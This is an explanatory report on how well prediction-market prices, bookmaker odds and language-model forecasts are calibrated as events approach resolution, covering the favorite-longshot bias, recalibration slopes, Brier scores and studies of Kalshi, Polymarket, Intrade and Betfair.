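# Miscalibration close to resolution in markets, human forecasts and language models

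## What does it mean for a probability to be calibrated close to resolution?

A probability forecast gives the chance that an event will happen, such as a 70% chance that a bill passes by Friday. A single forecast is almost impossible to check, because an event with a 70% chance still fails to happen three times in ten. A large set of forecasts is easier to check. The forecasts are calibrated if events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, events given a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time, and so on.

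Resolution is the moment when a question gets its answer. Much of the relevant news is already out in the last days, hours and minutes before it. Researchers disagree about whether this removes most of the errors in people's forecasts, partly because they measure different things under the same name.

### Why a price can stand for a probability

Much of the evidence comes from prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay $1 if a stated event happens and nothing if it doesn't. Most recent research studies Kalshi, which a US federal agency regulates, and Polymarket, which runs on a blockchain. A trader who believes that an event has a 70% chance should value the contract at 70 cents. If the price is 62 cents, that trader expects to gain 8 cents and has a reason to buy, while someone who puts the chance at 50% has a reason to sell. Buying pushes the price up and selling pushes it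 down until the two balance, so people usually read a price of 62 cents as a 62% chance.

Reading a market price as a calibrated probability assumes that the price matches the traders' average belief and that this belief matches how often such events happen. Page and Clemen, in *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?* (2013), note that the first condition roughly holds when traders are not very averse to risk, but it can fail even if nobody misjudges anything. Suppose every trader stakes the same budget and the median belief is 80%. At a price of 80 cents, half of them want to bet on the event and half want to bet against it. A dollar buys 1.25 contracts on the event, but it buys five against it because those cost only 20 cents each. Traders therefore want more contracts against the event than on it, and the price has to drop somewhat towards 50 cents before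 the two sides balance.

### The curve, the slope and the intercept

Calibration is usually shown with a reliability curve. An analyst groups forecasts by their stated probability, then plots that probability against the share of events in each group that happened. Calibrated forecasts fall on the diagonal. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, drew such curves from tens of millions of Kalshi trades. At a price of 75 cents, the smoothed curve is at 88.6% for political contracts and 69.1% for weather contracts.

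Comparing dozens of curves by eye is hopeless, so Le and others reduce each one to two numbers. They first convert probabilities to logits. The logit of a probability p is the natural logarithm of its odds:

logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

A probability of 0.50 has a logit of 0, 0.80 has 1.39, and 0.20 has −1.39. The scale stretches the extremes. Going from 98% to 99% about doubles the odds, from 49 to 1 up to 99 to 1, and counts for far more than going from 50% to 51%. The analyst then fits a straight line between the logit of the price and the logit of the true frequency:

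logit(true frequency) = a + b × logit(stated probability)

The fit is an ordinary logistic regression on prices and outcomes. The intercept a captures a general tilt towards yes or no. If a is −0.2, for example, contracts at 50 cents pay out only about 45% of the time. The recalibration slope b captures whether the probabilities are too timid or too extreme. Perfect calibration means a = 0 and b = 1. With a near 0, a slope above 1 means that the probabilities sit too close to 50%, which researchers call underconfidence. A slope below 1 means that they sit too close to 0 or 100%, which is overconfidence. (Applying a fitted a and b to correct new forecasts is known as Platt scaling.)

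For prices in the last hour before trading ended, Le estimated a slope of 1.34 for political contracts on Kalshi and 0.69 for weather contracts. A price of 0.80 has a logit of 1.386. If the intercept is zero, multiplying that by 1.34 gives 1.858, so political contracts at this price would resolve yes about 86.5% of the time. Multiplying by 0.69 gives 0.957, so weather contracts at the same price would resolve yes about 72% of the time.

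| Price | True frequency if b = 1.34 | True frequency if b = 0.69 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| 0.20 | 0.135 | 0.28 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.80 | 0.865 | 0.72 |
| 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.88 |

These conversions use only the slope, so they are illustrations, not estimates for any particular contract. Le also excluded all trades below 5 cents or above 95 cents, because a one-cent difference at those prices can be large enough on the logit scale to outweigh everything else. This is statistically sensible, but it removes the prices that contracts move towards as their outcomes become obvious.

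### The favorite-longshot bias

A favorite is an outcome priced as likely, and a longshot is one priced as unlikely. In the favorite-longshot bias, longshots are overpriced (or "overbet") and favorites are underpriced, so longshots win less often than their prices imply and favorites win more often. The b = 1.34 column in the table above shows this bias, and the b = 0.69 column shows the reverse. The name doesn't indicate the direction, and some popular accounts get it backwards.

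The pattern first turned up at American racetracks. Bets there go into a common pool, the track takes its cut, and the holders of winning tickets share the rest. Whelan (2026), in *Pari-Mutuel Betting Markets and the Favourite-Longshot Bias*, gives the example of a $1,000 pool with a 10% cut. If $450 of the pool is on the winner, each dollar bet on it returns $2. A horse's share of the pool, here 45%, acts as the crowd's probability that it will win.

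Griffith, in *Odds Adjustments by American Horse-Race Bettors* (1949), grouped horses by their odds, using results from 1947 weighted to represent 1,386 races, and counted the winners in each group. The odds were good overall, but after he corrected for the track's cut, favorites had won more often than their odds implied and longshots less often. Ali, in *Probability and Utility Estimates for Racetrack Bettors* (1977, reprinted in 2008), found a bias in the same direction in 20,247 harness races. Thaler and Ziemba described the bias for a general audience of economists in a 1988 column on anomalies, and suggested that bets on extreme favorites might even make money. Snowberg and Wolfers, in *Explaining the Favorite-Longshot Bias* (2010), found no such profit in 5.6 million US horse starts from 1992 to 2001. Backing the favorite in every race lost 5.5% of the money staked, while backing horses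 at 100 to 1 or longer lost about 61%. They mention only a few exceptions to the bias in the literature, from Hong Kong and Japan.

In Griffith's paper, horses went from overbet to underbet as their probability rose past about 0.16, or 0.20 going by the odds the track displayed, well below 0.50. The average race had nine horses, so a horse with 30% of the pool was a strong contender and tended to be underbet. In a yes-or-no market with no intercept, the changeover is at 50 cents, so a 30-cent contract is on the longshot side. "Too close to 50%" is therefore an accurate description of the bias in that kind of market, but only loosely accurate for Griffith's races.

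Many studies report the bias as money lost rather than as a gap in probability, which makes it look larger at the longshot end. A 10-cent contract that pays out 5% of the time loses half the buyer's stake, while a 90-cent contract that pays out 95% of the time earns under 6%, though both prices are off by five points. In *The Favorite-Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026) examined 588 million trades on Polymarket and found that purchases below 10 cents lost 19.3 cents per dollar, while purchases at 90 cents or more earned 0.83 cents. Such figures don't mean much unless the reader knows what the analyst counted. When each contract counts equally, regardless of trading volume, the loss on longshots shrinks to 6.3 cents. When related contracts are first grouped by event, it becomes a gain of 4.1 cents.

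### Accurate and calibrated are different things

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example. If an event has a true chance of 60%, a forecaster who gives it 60% has an expected Brier score of 0.24, while one who gives it 100% has an expected score of 0.40, even though both would pick the same winner.

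With forecasts grouped by stated probability, the score splits into parts:

Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + uncertainty

The calibration error is the average squared distance between each group's stated probability and its observed frequency. Discrimination measures how far the groups' observed frequencies are from the overall average, which shows how well the forecasts separate events that happen from events that don't. Statisticians often call this term "resolution", which is easily confused with the resolution of a question. Uncertainty depends only on how often the events happen overall, so the forecaster can't affect it.

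A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated and still quite useless. About 38% of the resolved Kalshi contracts in Le's data ended in yes. A forecaster who gave every contract a 38% probability would have almost no calibration error but no discrimination, and would have a Brier score of about 0.24.

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures calibration alone, as the average absolute gap between stated probability and observed frequency, with each group of forecasts weighted by its size. The calibration term of the Brier score averages squared gaps instead, so the two measures differ, although Yang and colleagues equate them in a footnote. For political contracts on Kalshi, Le reports an ECE of 0.117 and a calibration term of 0.024. Neither number shows the direction of the error, which has to be read from the calibration slope or curve.

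In a made-up example, 1,000 contracts trade at only three prices, and an analyst looks at them a week before resolution and again an hour before.

| | A week before | An hour before |
|---|---|---|
| At 10 cents | 100 contracts, 5 pay out | 400 contracts, 20 pay out |
| At 50 cents | 800 contracts, 400 pay out | 200 contracts, 100 pay out |
| At 90 cents | 100 contracts, 95 pay out | 400 contracts, 380 pay out |
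| Brier score | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| ECE | 0.01 | 0.04 |

In this table, the Brier score falls by more than half because news has moved most contracts away from 50 cents, nearly always in the right direction. But a 10-cent contract still pays out half as often as its price implies, exactly as it did a week earlier. The ECE quadruples because more of the contracts are now at the badly calibrated prices. It is therefore fair to say that the market gets better near the end, judged by the Brier score, or that it gets worse, judged by the ECE.

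Accuracy and calibration also diverge in real markets. Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026), in *Makers and Takers*, found that Kalshi prices grow more accurate as closing approaches, but that the same trades show a clear favorite-longshot bias. The divergence is starker in Le's comparison of six subject areas, where political contracts had the lowest Brier score, 0.119, but by far the worst calibration. Crypto contracts had a Brier score of 0.174 and an ECE of only 0.007. Political contracts had the lower Brier score because their prices separated winners from losers well enough to more than offset their poor calibration.

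### Close to which moment?

Suppose a market offers a contract on whether a minister will resign by 31 December. If the minister resigns on 3 March, the outcome becomes certain that day. Trading may end at yet another time, perhaps that evening, when the exchange closes the contract. Someone who bought on 2 March did so ten months before the scheduled deadline but one day before the outcome became certain. If the minister stays in office, the deadline, the end of trading and the moment the outcome becomes certain roughly coincide.

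A trader on 2 March knows only the deadline. The other two times become known afterwards, and sorting trades by them can by itself make prices look somewhat miscalibrated.

Studies measure the time left before resolution differently, sometimes without much discussion. Le measures from the trade to the contract's close, so the slopes of 1.34 and 0.69 describe the last hour of trading. The outcome may already be clear by then. For example, a contract on a day's highest temperature could trade into the evening, well after the hottest part of the day. Le's Polymarket timestamps are also off by around three hours, so they can't support any claim about the final hour on that platform.

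Yang and colleagues count back from the moment when outcomes are determined. They do this for whole events, which may contain many contracts, using the time when the last contract resolves. For example, one event covers which individuals President Trump would officially meet in 2025. The outcome of a contract on one foreign leader could be known in February, while the event stays open until December. At racetracks, betting closes before the race starts, so even the final odds come from people who have seen none of it, whereas a market on a football match may stay open during play.

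### Two kinds of probability in a language model

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produce text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next, and the software picks one.

Suppose someone asks a model how likely a bill is to pass, and the model writes "80%". This is its stated probability. The token probabilities behind that answer might have been 35% for "80", 30% for "75" and the rest spread over other numbers. These are the probabilities of the model writing each number, not of the bill passing. A researcher can get closer to a forecast by asking for a yes or no answer and reading the probability of the token "Yes". But that probability depends on the wording of the question and on the model's training, and it may differ from the stated probability, as when a model puts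 97% on "Yes" but writes "80%" when asked for a number.

Either number can be used to plot a reliability curve, and the two curves can have different slopes. Yang and colleagues had each model write a probability and a short rationale for every contract, so their results concern stated probabilities.

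## Are market prices better or worse calibrated as resolution approaches?

Months before an event, prediction market prices are usually too close to 50%. Several large studies find that this error shrinks as resolution approaches, but one study of Kalshi finds almost no shrinkage over the last ten days. In the final day or so, the direction of the error seems to depend on the subject, as political prices tend to stay too close to 50% while weather prices become too extreme.

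### Months ahead, prices are too timid

Page and Clemen collected 512,612 transactions from 1,787 markets on Intrade, an online exchange for contracts on sport, elections and other events. The markets opened between 2002 and 2007 and stayed open for about a month or longer.

Half a million transactions contain much less information than half a million independent observations would, because many of them depend on the same event. A single announcement settles the contracts on all five nominees for an Academy Award, however often people traded each one. Page and Clemen therefore grouped markets with linked outcomes into 597 "competitions". One competition, for example, contained every market on George W. Bush's re-election in 2004. They then drew ten transactions at random from each competition, so that the presidential race didn't dominate the sample, and estimated how often contracts at each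 price paid out. To get a margin of error, they used a clustered bootstrap: they redrew whole competitions at random 400 times and checked how much these estimates varied.

Contracts priced at 20 cents paid out 15.3% of the time, and those priced at 80 cents paid out 87.4%. In politics the figures were 10.9% and 92.8%, while the other markets were only slightly miscalibrated. On the logit scale, these are recalibration slopes of about 1.2 to 1.4 for all markets together and 1.5 to 1.8 for politics.

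Those figures mix prices from the day before expiration with prices from a year before. Page and Clemen also drew separate curves for prices one day from expiration, up to ten days, 11 to 100 days, and more than 100 days. Prices near expiration were reasonably well calibrated, and the bias was strongest beyond 100 days. This bias was stronger in both political and non-political markets, although splitting the data this finely widens the margins of error.

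To put a number on the effect of time, they fitted a curve that gives the price as a function of the true probability q:

price = δq^γ / (δq^γ + (1 − q)^γ)

Taking logits gives logit(price) = ln δ + γ × logit(q). This is the recalibration line with price and probability swapped, so γ equals 1/b, and a γ below 1 means prices are too close to 50%. For all prices together, Page and Clemen estimated a γ of 0.80, which is a recalibration slope of 1.25. When they let γ vary with the time left, they estimated it as 0.88 minus 0.001 for each day to expiration. That gives a slope of about 1.14 at expiration, 1.28 at 100 days and 1.72 at 300 days. The time coefficient is statistically significant, but they report it to only one significant digit, so the value for 300 days is very rough.

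In a version of the formula that includes the market's subject, γ is a further 0.33 lower for political markets. That gives a political market at expiration a γ of about 0.65 and a slope of about 1.5. But the formula subtracts the same 0.33 at every horizon, so it can't show whether the political bias fades faster or slower than the rest of the bias, and it doesn't prove that political prices stay badly biased to the end.

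The bias was stable enough to trade on. Page and Clemen found it in the older half of their markets, then tested simple trading rules on the newer half. Buying every contract priced above 50 cents and selling every contract priced below 50 cents returned 9.55% on average. The profit disappears for a trader who discounts future money at 25%. Page and Clemen attribute the bias to traders' reluctance to tie up their money for months.

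### Near the end, the average hides opposite errors

Le measured calibration much closer to resolution, using 353 million trades on 429,000 contracts from Kalshi and Polymarket. Le sorted the Kalshi trades into 216 groups by subject, trade size and time left until closing, and fitted a recalibration line to each. The average slope is 1.32 more than a month before closing and 0.99 in the last hour.

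A slope of 0.99 looks like near-perfect calibration, but the separate slopes for each subject are much less reassuring. Here are some of them, with all trade sizes combined:

| Kalshi contracts | Last hour | 3–6 hours | 12–24 hours | 2–7 days | Over a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 1.34 | 1.32 | 1.48 | 1.83 | 1.73 |
| Sports | 1.10 | 0.90 | 1.05 | 1.04 | 1.74 |
| Crypto | 0.99 | 1.07 | 1.01 | 1.12 | 1.36 |
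| Finance | 0.96 | 1.03 | 0.98 | 1.07 | 1.20 |
| Weather | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.91 | 1.20 | 1.37 |
| Entertainment | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 1.07 | 0.96 |

More than a month before resolution, every subject except entertainment shows the classic bias, although Le describes this long-horizon pattern as common to all six. In the last hour, the slopes for politics and weather are on opposite sides of 1, so their errors partly cancel in the average. Correcting all Kalshi prices with the average slope would therefore barely change either error.

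In politics, the slope is above 1 in eight of Le's nine time groups. The exception is the group from one to three hours before closing, where it is 0.93. Le attributes this to an unusual mix of contracts. Contracts about the Trump administration make up 63% of the group's trades and have a slope of 1.08, while Electoral College contracts have a slope of 1.81 and contracts about the Biden administration have a slope of −0.14, meaning that higher-priced contracts paid out less often. But leaving out the Trump contracts only lowers the overall slope to 0.88, and leaving out the Electoral College contracts lowers it to 0.69, so the dip doesn't come from one dominant set of contracts. A more cautious reading is that political trading in any window of a few hours comes from a handful of events, so a few surprises can change the slope a lot.

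### How solid are the slopes?

Trades on the same event share an outcome, so the slopes are much less certain than they would be if the millions of trades were independent. Allowing for this made Le's standard errors roughly 50 times as large. In a statistical model that uses these larger errors, estimation noise accounts for about half of the variation among the 216 slopes. Subject, time and trade size explain about 46%, with a plausible range of 31% to 62%.

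The model also pulls the noisy estimates towards each other. In the last hour, the slopes for politics and weather are 0.65 apart in the table but only about 0.15 apart in the model, for trades of average size. If the common slope in the last hour is 0.99, the model's slopes are near 1.05 for politics and 0.90 for weather, so an 80-cent contract would pay out about 81% of the time in politics and 78% in weather. With the slopes in the table, those figures would be 86.5% and 72%.

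Part of the difference comes from how the table counts trades. It weights each trade by its number of contracts, so a trade of 10,000 contracts counts 10,000 times as much as a trade of one. This matters a great deal in politics, because the largest trades took place at the most underconfident prices, meaning those too close to 50 cents. The slope is 1.74 for political trades of more than 100 contracts and 1.19 for trades of a single contract. Counting each trade once lowers the political slopes by 0.33 on average, and by 0.54 for trades made two days to a week before resolution. With Le's slope of 1.83 for that period, a 70-cent political contract would pay out about 83% of the time, compared with 75% if the slope were 0.54 lower. Both methods show the same direction of error, but they imply quite different corrections to an actual price.

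The slope doesn't capture a general tilt towards yes or no, which the intercept measures. Intercepts average almost exactly zero in politics. In weather they average −0.15, so a typical weather contract priced at 50 cents pays out about 46% of the time. Crypto has nearly perfect slopes close to resolution but the largest intercepts in absolute terms, mostly because of groups with little trading.

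All these slopes exclude prices below 5 cents or above 95 cents. Le found the same ranking of subjects using a wider range of 2 to 98 cents. This supports the comparison between subjects, but it gives little evidence about whether a 3-cent contract is worth 3 cents.

### Does the same contract improve?

Contracts that people trade a month before closing must stay open for at least a month, while many of those traded in the last hour opened the same day. A slope that falls with time could therefore come from a change in which contracts are traded rather than from better prices on each one.

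Le checked this with 2,859 Kalshi contracts that traded in all of four periods: the last day, the rest of the last week, the rest of the last month, and earlier. In politics, the slope was 1.63 more than a month out, 1.34 in the rest of the last month, 1.24 in the rest of the last week, and 1.34 in the last day. The same political contracts did improve, but mostly before the last month and not at all within the last week. In sports, the slope fell from 1.37 more than a month out to 0.89 in the last day. The results for weather and crypto varied erratically, since few of those contracts last that long and the ones that do are unusual. Le concludes that the changes over time in weather and crypto depend on which contracts Kalshi offers.

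Restocchi, McGroarty and Gerding (2019), in *The temporal evolution of mispricing in prediction markets*, found that the favorite-longshot bias depends on a market's total lifetime, not only on the time left. Longer markets had a smaller bias when averaged over their whole lives, but a larger one in the last trading days. If only the time left mattered, longer markets should have had a larger average bias, because they have more prices from far ahead of resolution. The larger bias near the end fits Le's political contracts, which were long-lived and still had a slope of 1.34 in the last day. It fits less well with Page and Clemen's markets, which were all fairly long-lived but had reasonable prices near the end.

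### Polymarket gives a less regular picture

Le's Polymarket timestamps are too imprecise to analyze the last three hours before closing, so the comparison with Kalshi leaves out that period. Politics is again the outlier, with an average slope of 1.45, against 1.06 for both sports and crypto. The politics slope is 1.51 three to six hours before closing, peaks at 2.08 between two days and a week, and is only 1.08 beyond a month, the lowest of the seven usable values. Le suggests that the peak reflects contracts on the 2024 US election, which people traded most heavily a few days before they resolved. The sports slope rises from 0.92 to 1.34 over the same range, and the crypto slope stays between 0.97 and 1.16.

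*The Price is (Almost) Right* (2026), a Princeton undergraduate thesis, finds a clearer pattern on Polymarket than Le does. It covers 188,509 resolved markets with daily prices from November 2022 to December 2025. The overall slope is 1.112, and the favorite-longshot bias appears in every subject and is worse at longer horizons. The thesis uses daily observations where Le uses individual trades, so a few days of heavy election trading have less influence on its results. When it calculates margins of error by resampling whole events, the results for two of its horizon bands are no longer statistically significant. Both the thesis and Le therefore find that Polymarket prices are too close to 50% overall, but the effect of time is less certain there than on Kalshi.

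Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe also compare subjects, but their results combine all horizons. In politics, Polymarket purchases below 10 cents lost money and purchases at 90 cents or more made money, whether each contract or each dollar counted equally. The same was true in crypto. In sports, longshots made money on average, but the margins of error included zero. Politics is thus the subject in which the favorite-longshot bias is most consistent across exchanges and methods.

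### Weather prices become too extreme

Le measures time back from the end of trading, so the weather slope of 0.69 could reflect trades made after the temperature had already peaked, rather than forecasts of the peak.

Qiu and Qiu (2026), in *Time-Varying Favorite-Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets*, avoid most of this problem by counting back from when the temperature peaks. Each daily Polymarket market covers one city and usually offers 7 to 11 temperature ranges, exactly one of which wins. They took the average price of each range at 11 points between 48 hours and one hour before the peak, and compared it with how often such ranges won. Their main analysis covers 1,585 of these markets, from December 2025 to May 2026.

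Six hours before the peak, ranges priced between 75 and 95 cents won about 10 percentage points less often than their prices implied. These favorites were overpriced throughout the last 12 hours. Longshots were overpriced by much less, about 0.9 points at 48 hours before the peak. That error shrank as the peak approached and became slight underpricing between nine and three hours before it. Overpriced favorites and underpriced longshots are the reverse of the classic favorite-longshot bias, and Le found the same reversal for weather on Kalshi. Le's slope of 0.73 for three to six hours before closing would mean that an 85-cent contract pays out 78% of the time, an error of 7 points. The 10-point and 7-point errors shouldn't be expected to match closely, because they come from different exchanges and one is timed to the peak and the other to closing.

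The result also held up in a small test on later data. Across 184 trades in July 2026, betting against these favorites during the last 12 hours would have returned about 51% after fees, with a margin of error from about 2% to 103%. The test ignored the gap between buying and selling prices, so it doesn't show that anyone could have earned this return. Traders also can't know in advance exactly when the temperature will peak, so counting the hours back from the peak still relies on a little hindsight.

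Overall accuracy still improved. The Brier score in Qiu and Qiu was lowest an hour before the peak, and most of the improvement came in the last 12 hours. The large error on favorites had little effect on the overall score because only a small share of the ranges had high prices.

The evidence on weather markets is mixed. In Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe's Polymarket data, when each contract counts equally, weather contracts below 10 cents lose 25% and favorites at 90 cents or more make a small profit. When each dollar counts equally, the cheap contracts gain 25% and the favorites roughly break even. These figures include prices from days before resolution and leave out prices from 75 to 90 cents, which make up most of the range that Qiu and Qiu studied. The evidence that weather favorites are overpriced is therefore fairly good, but only for the last hours before resolution and for prices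 short of near-certainty.

### Cheap Kalshi contracts stay overpriced

Bürgi and colleagues found a classic bias at every point they measured in the last ten days before closing, which is hard to reconcile with a bias that fades as resolution approaches. They studied 46,282 Kalshi contracts from 2021 to April 2025 that were open for at least 24 hours and had at least $1,000 of trading. They used each contract's last price before closing and, where available, its price at 24-hour intervals up to ten days earlier. This gave 156,986 prices, or over 300,000 when they counted the yes and no sides separately.

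They then regressed the profit on a yes contract, before fees, on its price:

profit = α + ψ × price

If prices are calibrated, α and ψ are both zero. If α is negative and ψ is positive, cheap contracts lose money and expensive ones do better. The table gives some of the estimates of ψ, with the profits that the fitted lines imply at two prices.

| Time before closing | Yes contracts | ψ | Profit at 10 cents | Profit at 90 cents |
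|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last trade | 46,282 | 0.036 | −1.7 cents | +1.2 cents |
| 1 day | 26,835 | 0.017 | −1.3 cents | +0.1 cents |
| 2 days | 13,996 | 0.041 | −1.6 cents | +1.7 cents |
| 5 days | 9,918 | 0.029 | −1.3 cents | +1.0 cents |
| 10 days | 6,754 | 0.038 | −1.3 cents | +1.7 cents |

Market prices do not become steadily better or worse calibrated as resolution approaches, and the bias in the last trade is about as large as it was ten days earlier. Prices did become more accurate over those ten days. The average gap between price and outcome fell every day and dropped steeply on the last day.

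These errors are much smaller than those implied by Le's political slopes. Setting aside a slight general tilt against yes, a ψ of 0.036 means an error of about 1.4 points at 10 and 90 cents, roughly what a recalibration slope of 1.08 would produce. Even so, the line for the last trade implies that a 3-cent contract loses 1.9 cents on average, or 64% of the stake. Buyers of contracts at 10 cents or less lost over 60% on average, while those who paid more than 50 cents made small gains.

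Patient traders lost money too. Each Kalshi trade has a maker, whose offer is waiting in the market, and a taker, who accepts it. Counting every contract equally and including fees, makers lost 9.6% on average and takers 31.5%, and both did worse on cheap contracts. At the last trade before closing, makers' losses on cheap contracts were about as bad as takers'. Bürgi and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which traders disagree and slightly overestimate small probabilities.

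Thin trading doesn't explain the bias either, since it appeared in the most heavily traded fifth of contracts as well as the least traded. The bias may be weakening, though, as ψ fell from 0.048 in 2024 to 0.021 in the first months of 2025.

Two studies of the same exchange differ on which subjects have the most biased prices. Bürgi and colleagues estimated a bias (ψ) of 0.058 for crypto, 0.031 for weather and 0.022 for politics, though the politics estimate was not clearly different from zero. Le found almost the reverse, with a strong bias in politics, very little in crypto, and weather prices that were too extreme near resolution.

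The two studies cover mostly different prices. About two-thirds of the prices in Bürgi and colleagues' data are at 10 cents or below, or at 90 cents or above, while Le discards everything outside 5 to 95 cents. Bürgi and colleagues count each contract once a day and exclude the hourly crypto markets, whereas a heavily traded contract can dominate Le's estimates. Bürgi and colleagues' data also ends eight months earlier. It is therefore quite possible that very cheap weather contracts and weather favorites at 80 cents are both overpriced. The sign of a single estimate for weather would then depend on which group has more weight.

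The evidence that prices are too close to 50% months ahead is therefore stronger than the evidence for any claim about the last day. It comes from Intrade and Kalshi, with weaker support from Polymarket. Within the last day, political prices between 5 and 95 cents usually stay too close to 50%, sports prices are close to calibrated, and weather favorites are overpriced. Separately, the cheapest Kalshi contracts remain poor value until the last trade.

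## What goes wrong in the last hours and minutes?

Averages over the last day or even the last hour can hide an error that lasts only a few minutes. Live sport is the best place to look for one, because there are thousands of games a year and everyone sees the news at about the same time. In the closing minutes of a game, traders usually pay too much for the losing side. Researchers have found this bias on Intrade, Betfair and Kalshi, though they disagree widely about its size. One study of soccer reports the opposite bias, largely because it defines a longshot differently. Weather markets are a real exception, since traders there pay too much for the leading temperature range.

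### Most prices are sound when the game starts

A late error is more informative if earlier prices were accurate. *When Do Markets Fully Process Public Information?* (2026) compares the prices of 2,839 Kalshi contracts on 1,421 games with the results. It finds no large mispricing before the games, and it finds that forecasts became more accurate over the last 24 hours.

The evidence from soccer is much larger. It comes from Betfair, the biggest betting exchange, where customers bet against each other instead of against a bookmaker. Whelan (2026), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, took the last prices before kickoff in 200,622 matches from 2022 to 2024. For each possible result (home win, away win or draw), Whelan calculated the error, meaning the outcome (1 or 0) minus the probability implied by the price, and fitted a line:

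error = 0.0020 − 0.0041 × probability

The fitted error is never more than about 0.2 percentage points, and a statistical test can't distinguish the line from zero.

In *Informational efficiency and behaviour within in-play prediction markets*, Angelini, De Angelis and Singleton (2022) got a very different line from 1,004 English Premier League matches played between 2009 and 2014 and traded on the same exchange. For home teams, their intercept is 0.094 and their slope is −0.260, so a home team priced at 10% would win about 17% of the time, and one priced at 80% about 69%. This is a large reverse favorite-longshot bias before the match starts.

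Whelan suspects that this sample was too small or unrepresentative. But Angelini and colleagues also tested a betting rule derived from these matches on the 2019/20 season, more than five years later. The rule backed teams with long odds and returned 52% before commission. That result is harder to dismiss, although only about 31 of the 175 bets won. Whelan's data also pools soccer matches from many competitions, so a bias specific to the Premier League might not show up in it. Across soccer as a whole, though, prices at kickoff look close to calibrated.

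### Late comebacks are overpriced

Page (2012), in *'It ain't over till it's over'*, found that traders overestimate the chance that a losing team will come back in the last minutes, and named this bias after Yogi Berra, the baseball player famous for the line in the title. Errors were minor for most of a contract's life but grew sharply in its last moments. The data covered about 1,100 US sports markets on Intrade, according to Whelan's summary, and large losses on longshots emerged in the final 15 minutes of games.

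This is consistent with Page and Clemen's finding that Intrade prices were reasonably well calibrated near expiration. The shortest horizon they plotted was one day, so an error confined to the last 15 minutes would hardly show up in their results.

Whelan looked for the same bias on Betfair. The data records the available offers every second, so Whelan could usually tell makers from takers. On bets placed just before kickoff, takers lost 2.5% on average after commission and makers gained 0.6%. Takers did worst on longshots, while makers roughly broke even whatever the odds. We would expect these results on an exchange where takers pay a little extra to have their bets accepted immediately.

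The pattern was much the same 15 minutes into the match. Then returns on longshots got steadily worse. By 105 minutes after kickoff (roughly the 87th minute on the match clock, excluding half-time and added time), takers lost about 70% on the tenth of their bets with the lowest chance of winning. Makers who bet on longshots lost almost as much.

The makers' losses are better evidence of mispricing than the takers' losses. If only takers lost, the gap between the two prices on offer could explain their losses, with a fair price somewhere in the middle. But makers get the better of the two prices, and by the end of a match even that price was far too high for a longshot. Apart from commission, one side's loss on Betfair is the other side's gain, and takers who accepted offers on strong favorites did make small but statistically significant profits in the second half.

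The figure of 70% overstates how much calibration changed during the match. Whelan sorted bets into tenths by their chance of winning, and the lowest tenth contains far more bets with almost no chance in the 87th minute than at kickoff. If the recalibration slope were 1.2 throughout, a bet at 10 cents would lose 33% of the stake on average, and a bet at 1 cent would lose 60%. Losses in the lowest tenth would therefore grow as its longshots got longer, even if the slope never changed. The slope must have changed somewhat, because there was no detectable bias at kickoff, but the loss rates don't show by how much.

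In *How Market Prices React to Information*, Gauriot and Page (2020) avoid this problem by measuring gaps in probability at each price. They studied 7,703 Betfair matches from the top leagues of England, France, Germany, Italy and Spain between 2006 and 2014. Over whole matches, prices were very slightly too close to 50%. Using the same curve as Page and Clemen, they estimated a γ of 0.964, which is a recalibration slope of 1.04. A trader could have earned at most about 1.1% from the bias. Prices were very well calibrated in the first half. A small bias appeared in the second half and was clearest from the 76th minute onwards, when teams priced above 50 cents won more often than their prices implied.

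Whelan's data and Gauriot and Page's data cover separate sets of soccer matches, about a decade apart, and favorites became underpriced at a similar stage of the match in both. This late underpricing is therefore one of the better-supported findings about the last minutes before resolution.

### Bookmakers' late odds are worse still

Bookmakers also offer bets during play, and their late longshots are terrible value. In the lecture slides *In-Play Bets and Cash Out*, Whelan (2026) reports returns on the last odds that bookmakers quoted, usually very late in the game. The biggest Premier League longshots had an average implied chance of winning of only 0.4%, and bets on them lost 78% of the money staked. Bets on late longshots in NBA basketball lost 95%.

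Part of the increase arose, as on Betfair, because the longshots had become longer. But Whelan notes Premier League odds got worse even for longshots with the same implied chance of winning. NBA odds showed no favorite-longshot bias before games but developed a strong one as the games went on.

These losses are weaker evidence of what bettors believe than exchange prices are. A bookmaker sets the odds and includes a profit margin, and in the Premier League that margin rose by 1.6 percentage points between five minutes before kickoff and five minutes after it. For bets with a 0.4% chance of winning, one or two extra comebacks could also change the average loss a lot. The bookmaker results point in the same direction as the exchange results, but they are a poor guide to the size of the error in people's probabilities.

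### American football has a similar but messier pattern

In *Price Biases in a Prediction Market*, Borghesi examined 336,299 trades on Tradesports, an online exchange, covering 999 NFL (American football) games from the 2002 to 2004 seasons. The contracts paid out if the favorite won by more than a set number of points, a handicap meant to make the two sides roughly even. A high price late in a game means that the favorite is likely to beat the handicap.

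In the five days before kickoff, Borghesi found little sign that prices were wrong, although trading was thin. After kickoff, contracts far below 50 cents paid out less often than their prices implied, and contracts far above it paid out more often, which is the usual favorite-longshot bias. But contracts were also too expensive in general, by about 4.5 cents on a $1 payout, and even those between 50 and 60 cents seemed overpriced. Borghesi suggests that many users were accustomed to buying bets and reluctant to sell them. Basketball contracts on the same exchange had smaller errors, spread more evenly around 50 cents.

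Trades after touchdowns, the main scoring play, offer weak evidence of the Yogi Berra bias. Buyers lost an average of 6.6 cents when they bought after a touchdown that hurt the contract's chances, and 3.6 cents when they bought after one that helped. Traders may have stayed too confident in a side that had just suffered a setback, though the difference is only marginally significant. Borghesi's main comparison groups all trades after kickoff together, so we can't tell from it whether prices were worse in the fourth quarter than in the first.

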